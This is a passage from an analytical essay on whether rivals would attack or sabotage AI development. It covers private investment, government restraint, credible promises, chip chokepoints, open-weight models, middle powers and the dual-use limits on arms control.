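Suppose a rival sees a one-in-ten chance that the other government wants a military breakthrough, which would cause the sudden loss of 0.4 used in earlier examples. If only a government with that aim would pay for the program, a rival that sees the program becomes almost certain of the aim. Its expected loss rises from 0.04 to nearly 0.4, far above the 0.067 that a declining state will accept. But if firms would invest whether or not the government had that aim, seeing them invest leaves the rival's expected loss at 0.04, and it does not act against them.

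Private investment calms rivals in this way, but it also deprives them of an early warning. A government that wants a breakthrough can let firms do the expensive part in the open and take over the results at a late stage. This lowers the chance of detecting a military program, and below a certain level, Debs and Monteiro's model produces hidden programs and mistaken attacks. Governments may even have a reason to prefer this arrangement if visible state investment attracts restrictions from other countries. Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025) models how a government weighs its own investment in a strategic industry against that risk.

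All of this assumes that foreign governments distinguish between a company and its state, and they may not. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, gives three reasons why it may matter little that American AI comes from companies. The government could buy what it needs from them, it could become more closely involved with them later, and adversaries could believe the two are closely linked even if they are not.

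Xiao has evidence for the third. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to see how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) responded. He used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison from other data that followed a similar path before the event and treats any later gap as the effect. Military publications on AI increased significantly. Xiao's reading of the texts also indicated that Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power in AI. Patell and Guest quote the finding that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities."

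The researchers treated DeepMind as an example of American state power, although it was a fairly weak one, since it was based in London and had built a program to play a board game. But they were not the leaders who would decide on an attack. A rise in publications is also clearer evidence of interest in a technology than of fear of its owner.

Americans often see Chinese firms in a similar way. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes a Chinese system in which no company can keep its technology or data from the government. Chinese military purchasing is more mixed than this suggests. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that state-owned companies still lead AI-related defense procurement, but that newer private suppliers also play a substantial part despite continuing barriers. Many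 of these suppliers advertise to both civilian and military customers. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

Those contracts show who sells to the PLA but are weak evidence of who decides how fast Chinese AI advances. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so another company can adapt one for the army without DeepSeek's help. An American analyst who took every such tool as proof that Beijing directs DeepSeek would be reasoning much as the Chinese researchers did about DeepMind.

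Mistakes of this kind are dangerous when nobody is restraining the firms. A rival that regards companies as arms of the state will address its warnings to the government. If that government does not think it is responsible for what the companies do, it may not pass the warnings on. The next model release then looks to the rival like defiance, though the company may never have considered the warning.

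### Whether governments could stop their firms

The distinction between firms and governments might still not matter in practice, because every company operates under some government's laws, and a government that feared war could forbid investment in frontier AI. Deterrence would then work as it does for nuclear weapons, with regulation as an extra step.

The extra step matters because of what happens when a government does nothing. A nuclear weapons program ends if the government stops paying for it, while private AI development continues until the government intervenes. In the example above, a government with its own program gives it up once the chance of attack exceeds 18 percent. Suppose instead that firms pay for the technology, and that forbidding it would cost the government 0.15 in lost growth, tax revenue and political support. With q as the chance of attack, the government will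 leave the firms alone as long as

0.3(1 − q) − 0.8q > −0.15,

which holds until q reaches about 41 percent. The rival's threat has to be more than twice as believable to have the same effect, even though this government cares about the war loss as much as the first one did.

Stopping firms also does more economic harm as other businesses come to depend on them. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of that month, Fitzgerald reports. If the 0.15 rose to 0.4, the government would hold out until the chance of attack reached 64 percent.

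*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms* points out that the United States cannot make private companies work for it, apart from rare use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial production. But deterrence only requires the government to make firms stop, and governments routinely forbid companies from doing things, for instance through export controls.

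Enforcement could be the harder part. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain advanced AI unless they prepare now. It describes a system that would limit the computing power used in training, consolidate hardware, restrict research and include international verification. The first steps would be to track AI hardware and better understand what models can do. A government that had skipped these steps might have the authority to order a halt but no reliable way to tell whether firms had obeyed.

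*Digital Disintegration* (2025) claims that the authority of leading AI firms lies outside state control because a handful of companies dominate advanced chips, computing power and the underlying models. It also attributes the fragmentation of the digital world to states' efforts to confront those companies. States that can break up a global industry do not seem helpless against these firms, although dividing a market is easier than halting research.

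Defense contracts give Washington some influence, but not much. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Even if Anthropic had received all of it in the first half of 2026, it would have been about 1 percent of the company's revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The two sides went to court. The dispute shows that the government can punish a company that refuses to cooperate, but not that it could slow the whole industry or wants to.

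President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a rival could not rely on it as proof that Washington would stop a dangerous project.

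Firms might resist an industry-wide rule less than their spending suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down alone. The company expects to lose to competitors unless its AI can speed up the development of better AI. A government order that bound all the firms would remove much of that fear, whereas a foreign threat against one company would not reduce it.

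The objection is therefore right that allowing private AI development is a government's choice, which makes the resulting shift in power less exogenous than one caused by decades of economic growth. But a government can easily postpone deciding whether to restrain its firms, and a rival waiting for that decision may conclude that the government won't restrain them.

### What a government could promise

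A government unwilling to stop its firms might still promise not to misuse what they build. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable.

They call the first difficulty the power shift problem. In their model, a public promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as V(D), what an aggressive government would gain from dominating its rival:

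m ≥ V(D).

Suppose dominance is worth 0.5 and the penalty for breaking a promise, in lost trade, alliances and votes, is 0.6. The promise is then believable. If AI raises the value of dominance to 5, the same penalty is much too small to make the promise believable. The penalty may also shrink, because other countries would have less power to punish the United States, and American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them.

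Spending money to prove good intentions does not solve this. A government that plans to dominate has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war before it is ready, so it will spend as much as a peaceful government would, and the rival learns nothing from the spending. The same is true of costs that continue for years, if the government has to pay them whatever it does later.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c the rival's cost of preventive war and V(B) what the rival loses if it is dominated. The rival refrains from attacking only if

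p ≤ c / V(B).

Suppose the rival would lose 0.8 from war and 4 from domination (numbers invented here). It can then tolerate a 20 percent chance of a change. A 5 percent risk each year adds up to about 19 percent over four years and 23 percent over five, so the rival could trust a promise that had to last four years but not five. An election or the temptation of power could easily raise the yearly risk above 5 percent.

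Stronger promises would limit what the government could do. One option, much like Delaney's, is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI systems. Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and someone with a copy of the model can easily remove them. A rival would have to verify that every known system obeyed the rule and that no secret system existed. Both checks are harder when private companies own the models, because companies keep the details from competitors as well as from foreign governments.

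Another option is escrow. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This would give the government something concrete to lose. But companies own most such chips, so the government would have to buy them or persuade the owners to risk them. A stock of chips large enough to matter today might also be too small to matter to a country that already had powerful AI.

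Patell and Guest also suggest more conventional steps, such as giving Congress a stronger role in decisions to use force. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-enabled weapons might not meet that definition, because it could be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New oversight rules for secret weapons programs could reassure a rival, or alert it that such weapons were coming.

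Private ownership could make a government's promise to limit its use of AI more believable, because a company can refuse to help its own government. Anthropic did so in public, where China could see it. But the Pentagon's reaction suggests that the government would try to remove such a limit, and a competitor might supply what Anthropic would not. Companies' independence also makes it harder for Washington to promise that AI development will slow down.

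## Whether many developers make prevention futile

A rival that gives up on deterring another country's AI companies and decides to sabotage them has to stop several companies. Suppose it must attack each one separately, and each attack independently has a 0.8 probability of working. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples.) The probability of stopping all of them is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if there are five companies, and about 0.11 if there are ten.

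The attacker might settle for delay instead of stopping every developer. The length of the delay depends on the most advanced developer it fails to stop. Suppose the developers are one month apart, and the attacker works down from the leader with an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. If it stops the first three and misses the fourth, it gains three months. On average, it gains 2.7 months by attacking five developers and 3.6 by attacking ten. The average stays below four months however many it attacks, but Delaney's case for MAIM needs a delay of at least six.

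This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. The result is very different if the developers share a weakness, so that one attack stops either all of them or none.

| Developers | Separate attacks: chance of stopping all | Separate attacks: average delay | Shared weakness: chance of stopping all | Shared weakness: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 months | 80% | 0.8 months |
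| 5 | 33% | 2.7 months | 80% | 4 months |
| 10 | 11% | 3.6 months | 80% | 8 months |

A country that wants nuclear weapons usually has one program, so the first row describes it fairly well. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states have ever been able to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale, and that outsiders can easily notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing a border. AI development, by contrast, spans dozens of firms and many countries. In 2023, firms built 51 notable models and governments built two.

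Counts of notable AI models exaggerate the number of targets, because one company may build several models and many notable models are nowhere near the frontier. The developers' nationality matters too. If China fears American dominance, a second American developer could pose the same threat after the first was stopped, but a French one probably couldn't. Washington could also reduce the number of targets by merging the leading American developers into one project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

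### Inputs that developers share

Developers do share weaknesses. Many of them depend on chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers provide. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn describe how TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and how Nvidia dominates chip design. Developers that share a data center or power supply would also lose computing power together if it were disabled.

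The computers used for AI are concentrated in a few countries. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American total at roughly 16 times the Chinese total.

These chokepoints are more useful to Washington than to Beijing. The main suppliers are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington can ask them to stop selling to China, while Beijing would have to destroy or seize them. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would start a war and cut off the restricted Nvidia chips that smugglers bring into China.

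Even a successful attack on chip production would take a long time to hurt developers, because the chips they already own would keep working. Cutting the power to a data center stops its work immediately, but the operator may be able to restore power within weeks. An attacker therefore has to choose between a slow method that affects nearly every developer and a fast one that affects a few sites for a short time.

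Destroying some of a developer's machines may also achieve less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing a large share of its machines sets a developer back much less than the size of the loss suggests. If each step took ten times as much, a developer that lost half its computing power would fall back by only 0.3 of a step.

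Horowitz and Kahn expect the concentration of suppliers to be temporary. DeepSeek, for instance, is adapting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware.

Later developers also need less computing power than the first to reach the same level. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 148 on its capabilities index, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that Moonshot trained the model with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5's computing power is speculative, and the gap between the scores is well within their margins of error, but a large reduction is plausible. Some of it may come from copying the leaders rather than from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports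 that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

Whether chokepoints in the chip supply make prevention workable depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears a rival's lead, a shortage of chips can hold the rival back for as long as the newest models need the most computing power. A shortage is less useful against a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the computing power needed for that ability falls every year, which puts it within reach of more developers.

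### How close the field is

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, which Epoch AI puts at a little over three months. The top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Seven weeks probably understates how long a company stays ahead, because the model that takes the lead sometimes comes from the company that already held it. Epoch AI lists o1 as the record holder after o1-mini, and o3-pro after o3, all OpenAI models. Even so, an attacker that stopped the leading American company would soon face another American company with a model about as good.

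The gap between countries is wider. In data through 2025, Epoch AI finds that American developers built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the lag at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 in the spring of 2026.

Other measures make the two countries look almost equal. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models are 2.7 percent apart. The measures don't necessarily conflict, since a small difference in scores near the top of a test can represent months of work.

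In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one ranking of coding for websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model trailed the best American models at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into complete takeovers, and Kimi K3 turned none.

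By November the gap seemed to be growing. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier, and Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall as far as nine months behind. A government that acted on the July headline would have been responding to a rival that seemed to be drawing level but, by November, seemed to be falling behind.

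Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, thinks measurements of the American lead settle fewer questions than they should. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how large it had to be, nobody had a clear answer. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and judge China's whole AI industry by a few striking examples. If she is right, a seven-month lead may not reassure the United States.

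China also has several developers at a similar level. When CAISI tested another Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at China's own frontier. Washington therefore could not halt Chinese AI by stopping one company, just as Beijing could not halt American AI by stopping OpenAI.

### What a short lead is worth

A short lead reduces what an attacker gains by stopping the leader. Suppose a rival would lose 0.4 of the disputed benefits per year to the leader's next model, and would lose 0.2 once by sabotaging it. If another company in the same country would build an equivalent model seven weeks later, sabotage saves the rival 0.4 × 7/52, or about 0.05, roughly a quarter of the 0.2 it loses. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if the lead were longer than six months. If the rival would lose only 0.02 by sabotaging the model, a three-week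 lead would be enough.

The calculation changes if capability compounds. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is always seven weeks ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 10 percent more capable than its competitor. If it doubles every month, the leader is three times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 128 times. In the last case, the leader might be able to disable its competitors before they caught up. A short lead would then be decisive, and stopping the leader could be worth a great deal even if a second developer was close behind.

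But the second developer would then have the same advantage. If it also belonged to the rival country, the attacker would have to stop it within seven weeks, and then stop the next one. Compounding makes a successful attack more valuable, but it doesn't make succeeding against many developers any easier.

So far, leads have not compounded in this way. The top position has changed hands 17 times, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate also suggests that AI does not yet speed up research enough for progress to sustain itself.

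Followers also depend on the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind another rider to save energy. They can train on the answers of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also buy the same training data for less, or learn from published research, gossip and spies. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling its models through millions of exchanges, though several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

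In one respect, this weakens the argument that prevention is futile, because stopping a leader may slow its followers too. It also gives China a reason not to attack. If China halted all American development, its companies could still learn from the models Americans had already released. But they would have less left to copy as they caught up, and would then have to advance on their own with far fewer chips. An attack might therefore help China catch up but do little to help it overtake the United States. Given these figures, Mueller's suggestion that China would rather spy on American developers than sabotage them makes good sense.

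### Copies that survive an attack

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the machines that trained it. A strike on a data center might destroy hardware and interrupt training of the next model, but a developer that kept a copy elsewhere would still have its existing model. A nuclear program has no equivalent because nobody can copy enriched uranium.

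Some developers publish their models' weights. According to Epoch AI, the most capable of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag in hacking ability is probably longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch estimated six to seven months for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models made in April.

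AISI stresses that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. People can download the weights, pass them on, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Open models are also cheap to use. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models in its comparison, $46 with one open model and $1.19 with the other, which did not get as far.

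To keep an ability from spreading, an attacker would therefore have to act before a developer published or lost the weights. Theft shortens the time available, because a spy may copy a model that its developer never meant to release. A lagging state could also steal the weights instead of attacking, which would reduce its rival's lead without destroying anything, and perhaps without the rival knowing.

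Attacking a rival's hardware can still be useful even if copies of its models survive. One copy of a model can answer a few people's questions, but running many thousands of copies to do research takes large data centers. Destroying them would limit how much the rival could do with a model it still had. For the same reason, publishing a model helps countries with more chips more. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, the United States can run the model too, on far more chips. An open Chinese model therefore gives Washington much less reason to fear a power shift than a secret one of the same quality would, though it may give both governments reason to worry about criminals using it.

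Horowitz and Kahn go further, arguing that states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most business uses and the main military uses, such as intelligence and autonomous weapons. In that case, destroying a small group of companies or machines would not keep these uses from a rival. This is a strong objection to trying to prevent the military use of AI in general, but it does not apply to a superintelligence that only one developer had built and kept secret.

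### Several possible attackers

The two-state models leave out other countries that might attack the same program. If a breakthrough in one country would threaten several others, each of them would benefit from an attack but would rather another country carried it out. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose that one attack is enough, that stopping the program is worth 1 to each threatened state, and that the attacker alone pays a cost of 0.5. A single threatened state would certainly attack. With several, each attacks only often enough to leave the others indifferent between attacking and waiting. If n states face the decision and the cost is c, the chance that nobody attacks is

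c^(n/(n−1)).

With two states, the chance that at least one attacks is 75 percent. With five, it falls to 58 percent, and each state attacks only 16 percent of the time. But if a state loses only 0.05 by attacking, the chance with five states rises to 98 percent. States are therefore more likely to leave the attack to others when it means open war than when it means sabotage that would do them little harm. They could also agree to share the burden, although planning together would make the operation harder to keep secret.

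More possible attackers also means more chances for a mistake. Suppose that during a crisis each government has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and attacks if it does. The chance that at least one attacks is 23 percent with five governments and 40 percent with ten. One attack is enough to start a conflict, however cautious the other governments are. These totals would be lower if the governments relied on the same faulty intelligence, because they would tend to make the same mistake together.

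The victim may also blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have reason to sabotage American AI, and if it did, Washington might well suspect China first. A state that expected another country to be blamed would fear retaliation less.

Open-weight models could enable more states to attempt sabotage. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and a frontier developer's systems should be much harder to break into. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Both results show that skilled labor is becoming a smaller obstacle, but they don't establish that a small state could sabotage a leading developer.

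### What middle powers could do

Countries that are not leading AI powers and have no nuclear ally to protect them have good reason to fear someone else's AGI, since Fearon's reassurance does not apply to them. They are also poorly placed to use force against the United States or China, and their better options depend on what they supply.

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have companies that chipmakers or developers cannot easily replace. One of these governments could slow developers in several countries at once by withholding a machine or a material, which a series of separate attacks is unlikely to do. But that government would lose large export earnings and have to resist the great power that objected. Taiwan depends on American support against China, so using this influence against the United States would be extremely risky.

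Chinese developers have rented chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases after Washington tightened the rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has more computing power than it can rent out. The host countries thus bear part of the cost of Washington's policy. A host could restrict such rentals on its own, but the customer might move to a neighboring country.

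A country with little to withhold from others can still download open-weight models, which keep it within several months of the frontier for most purposes. This makes exclusion less frightening, but the country would still depend on foreign developers to keep publishing models and on foreign suppliers for chips.

Middle powers could also press for rules about behavior. Klyman and Piliero favor this approach because they doubt that anyone can contain the technology itself. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to limit dangerous maneuvers and give notice of some of them, but did not limit their fleets. A similar agreement for AI could require notice before large training runs. They also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. If governments accepted the same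 responsibility for AI, a threatened country would at least know which government to complain to, however many companies were involved.

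## Whether civilian value protects AI programs or raises the stakes

An attack on a leading AI developer would also hurt its customers. Some of them may be in the attacker's own country or in countries whose goodwill it needs, which is a reason not to attack. But customers use AI to become more productive, and a richer country can afford stronger armed forces. A rival might therefore fear a developer's commercial success even if no army ever used its models.

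The speed condition includes both effects. One raises the loss of power a declining state will accept, and the other raises the loss it faces. In the invented baseline, fighting costs the declining state 0.2 per period, and it will accept a drop of about 0.067 in its chance of winning a war. If lost trade, broken supply chains and retaliation raise that cost to 0.8, it will accept a drop of about 0.133. Now suppose the rival's military AI lowers the declining state's chance of winning by 0.05, and the rival's faster economic growth lowers it further.

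| Cost of attacking | Largest loss it will accept | Military loss of 0.05 alone | With an economic loss of 0.05 | With an economic loss of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.067 | Peace | Attack | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.133 | Peace | Peace | Attack |

The higher cost prevents war when growth adds 0.05 to the loss, but not when it adds 0.10. Even then, as in the earlier example of nuclear war, a declining state facing a cost of 0.8 attacks only if it fears its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

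The cost of fighting also matters less than the table suggests. An extra 0.09 in cost offsets only an extra 0.01 in lost power, because the rising state knows how much the declining state would suffer in a war and will later offer it that much less to keep the peace. Trade therefore makes the declining state more reluctant to fight but also easier to exploit. A temporary cost matters even less. If the extra 0.6 came from trade that recovered after a year, it would equal a permanent cost of only 0.06 and raise the limit from 0.067 to just 0.073.

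### What an attacker would lose

In the model, the cost of an attack is what the attacker itself loses, which may be far less than the damage it does. More than half of the Fortune 500 are substantial customers of Anthropic, but these are American companies, so a Chinese attack on Anthropic would mostly hurt Americans. China's own losses would come mainly from reduced business with those companies and American retaliation.

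Civilian users can make retaliation more likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a government could place its AI facilities near civilian populations so that an attacker would expect any strike to escalate. Supporters of MAIM instead recommend remote sites, which a rival can sabotage with few deaths. Neither location guarantees safety, and attackers have already hit commercial data centers in the Gulf.

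How much users lose also depends on how easily they can switch. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that many industry observers now see AI models as commodities, which businesses choose by price and ease of use. By some estimates, Chinese models cost an average of one-sixth as much as American ones for the same amount of text, and some American companies have cut back on AI after seeing the bills. A business that can change suppliers in a few days loses little when one developer goes offline, and one that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines loses even less, because its copy keeps working. An attack on data centers that serve many developers would do much more harm, so heavy use of AI protects the industry's shared infrastructure better than it protects any single company.

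Trade in chips could give both countries more to lose, and some American officials wanted it to. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). But Washington had permitted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, blocked them after DeepSeek's success, and later permitted them again. According to Brookings, this convinced Chinese authorities that the United States would cut off any chip their companies came to rely on. They told companies not to buy the H20, and at first they also kept out the more powerful H200. Brookings compares this to China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave a weaker domestic payment network time to catch up.

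Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so Brookings' conclusion by that June that American companies had no share left in China's AI chip market was premature. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

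But these sales were only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and in November the company said it had stopped the shipments, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A day earlier, the American government had moved to restrict chip sales to overseas data centers that could rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The two industries still depend on each other, but less than they did when Nvidia held just under 60 percent of the Chinese market, a Tom's Hardware figure that apparently refers to 2025.

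China probably needs American chips more than Nvidia needs Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The comparison supports the Council's argument for keeping export controls, but it includes Nvidia's worldwide output, so it does not show how far China falls short of its own needs. Brookings, which opposes wider controls, cites the analyst Paul Triolo's view that domestic chips can now meet the needs of China's companies and armed forces.

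Even if the Council is right, this dependence may not restrain Beijing for long. Trade discourages an attack only if the attack would end the trade. If Washington is going to cut off chips anyway, attacking would not cost China its supply, and it may want to act before the shortage gets worse. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Japan had depended on the United States for most of its oil, and that dependence was one reason it attacked a few months after Washington stopped the supply.

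The United States also depends on China, notably for rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. China stopped exporting them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, which according to Fortune probably helped persuade President Trump to allow some AI chip sales again. An American government considering sabotage would have to expect another cutoff. The United States also has a strong incentive to find other suppliers, and once it had them it would have less to lose by attacking China.

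### Whether growth becomes military power

Economic growth shifts power more slowly than most people worried about AI assume, unless the growth is extraordinary. Suppose two countries have equally large economies and an even chance of winning a war, and that each country's chance always equals its share of their combined output. With a cost of fighting of 0.2, the declining state will accept a drop of 0.078 in its chance. To exceed that through growth alone, its rival's economy would have to become 37 percent larger than its own within a year. If military AI were already reducing its chance by 0.05, a 12 percent advantage would be enough. (These numbers are invented, but China's economy outgrew America's by about 12 percentage points in 2007.)

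Analysts disagree about whether AI could produce such a gap. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AGI to transform economic and military power, perhaps by the early to mid-2030s. Brookings cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky's judgment that each new generation of models brings only marginal improvements. These views partly concern different things. Kedrosky is writing about products that companies can buy today, while AGI is still a forecast, and a government deciding whether to attack would have to rely on that forecast.

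Brookings also thinks Chinese officials care less about having the best model than about getting good models into factories and offices quickly. The government's AI Plus policy encourages companies to use AI in science, industry and consumer services. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run AI cheaply on a large scale.

China could be the rising state if widespread use matters most, even while its models remain months behind, but the United States is rising if having the most capable model matters most. Each government might believe in its own approach and feel no need to attack. But if each fears the other's strengths, both would see themselves as declining, and the risk of war would be higher than if only one did.

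Wealth does not automatically become military power. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the United States kept a small army until it entered the First World War. A rival that worries only about another country's growing economy can wait to see whether that country starts to arm. Waiting is much safer if arming takes years and is easy to see.

Vaynman and Volpe think AI will make arming faster and harder to see. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the two sides quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that an army might use AI to convert a civilian drone network in hours instead of months by retraining its software. That seems plausible for reconnaissance, but for attacks the army would still need explosives, trained operators and replacement drones. The time this takes may give a rival some warning, though less than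 a conventional arms buildup would.

### What makes a technology hard to control

A rival that cannot tell whether civilian AI is turning into military AI might try to negotiate limits and inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this is easier for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself, and the paper focuses on two properties, distinguishability and integration.

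Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It is high when the military version looks different from the civilian one, follows a different development path, is kept in different places or would take a long time to make from the civilian version. When it is low, a state can hide weapons work behind civilian activity, so its rival needs close inspections to detect cheating.

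Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. High integration makes inspections dangerous to the host country, because inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many others or about valuable commercial secrets.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
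| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons and drones since 2006: no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone," where states need intrusive inspections to trust each other but cannot safely allow them. AI fits this description well. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and an inspector could not tell which it was doing by looking at the data center. To find out, the inspector might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the state uses the model, and this access could reveal weaknesses throughout the state's economy and armed forces.

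Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States wanted to freeze the number of long-range missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same rockets and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. American negotiators therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States could now tell them apart, so it dropped its demand for inspections, which made agreement on missile limits easier.

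Military satellites and spacecraft became harder to distinguish from civilian ones over the same period. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Americans said the shuttle would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

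Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, and judged that most of the evidence strongly supported their theory. The rocket and satellite cases are persuasive because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. The broader test is less convincing because Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they list no serious attempt at a treaty, so verification may not have been the obstacle.

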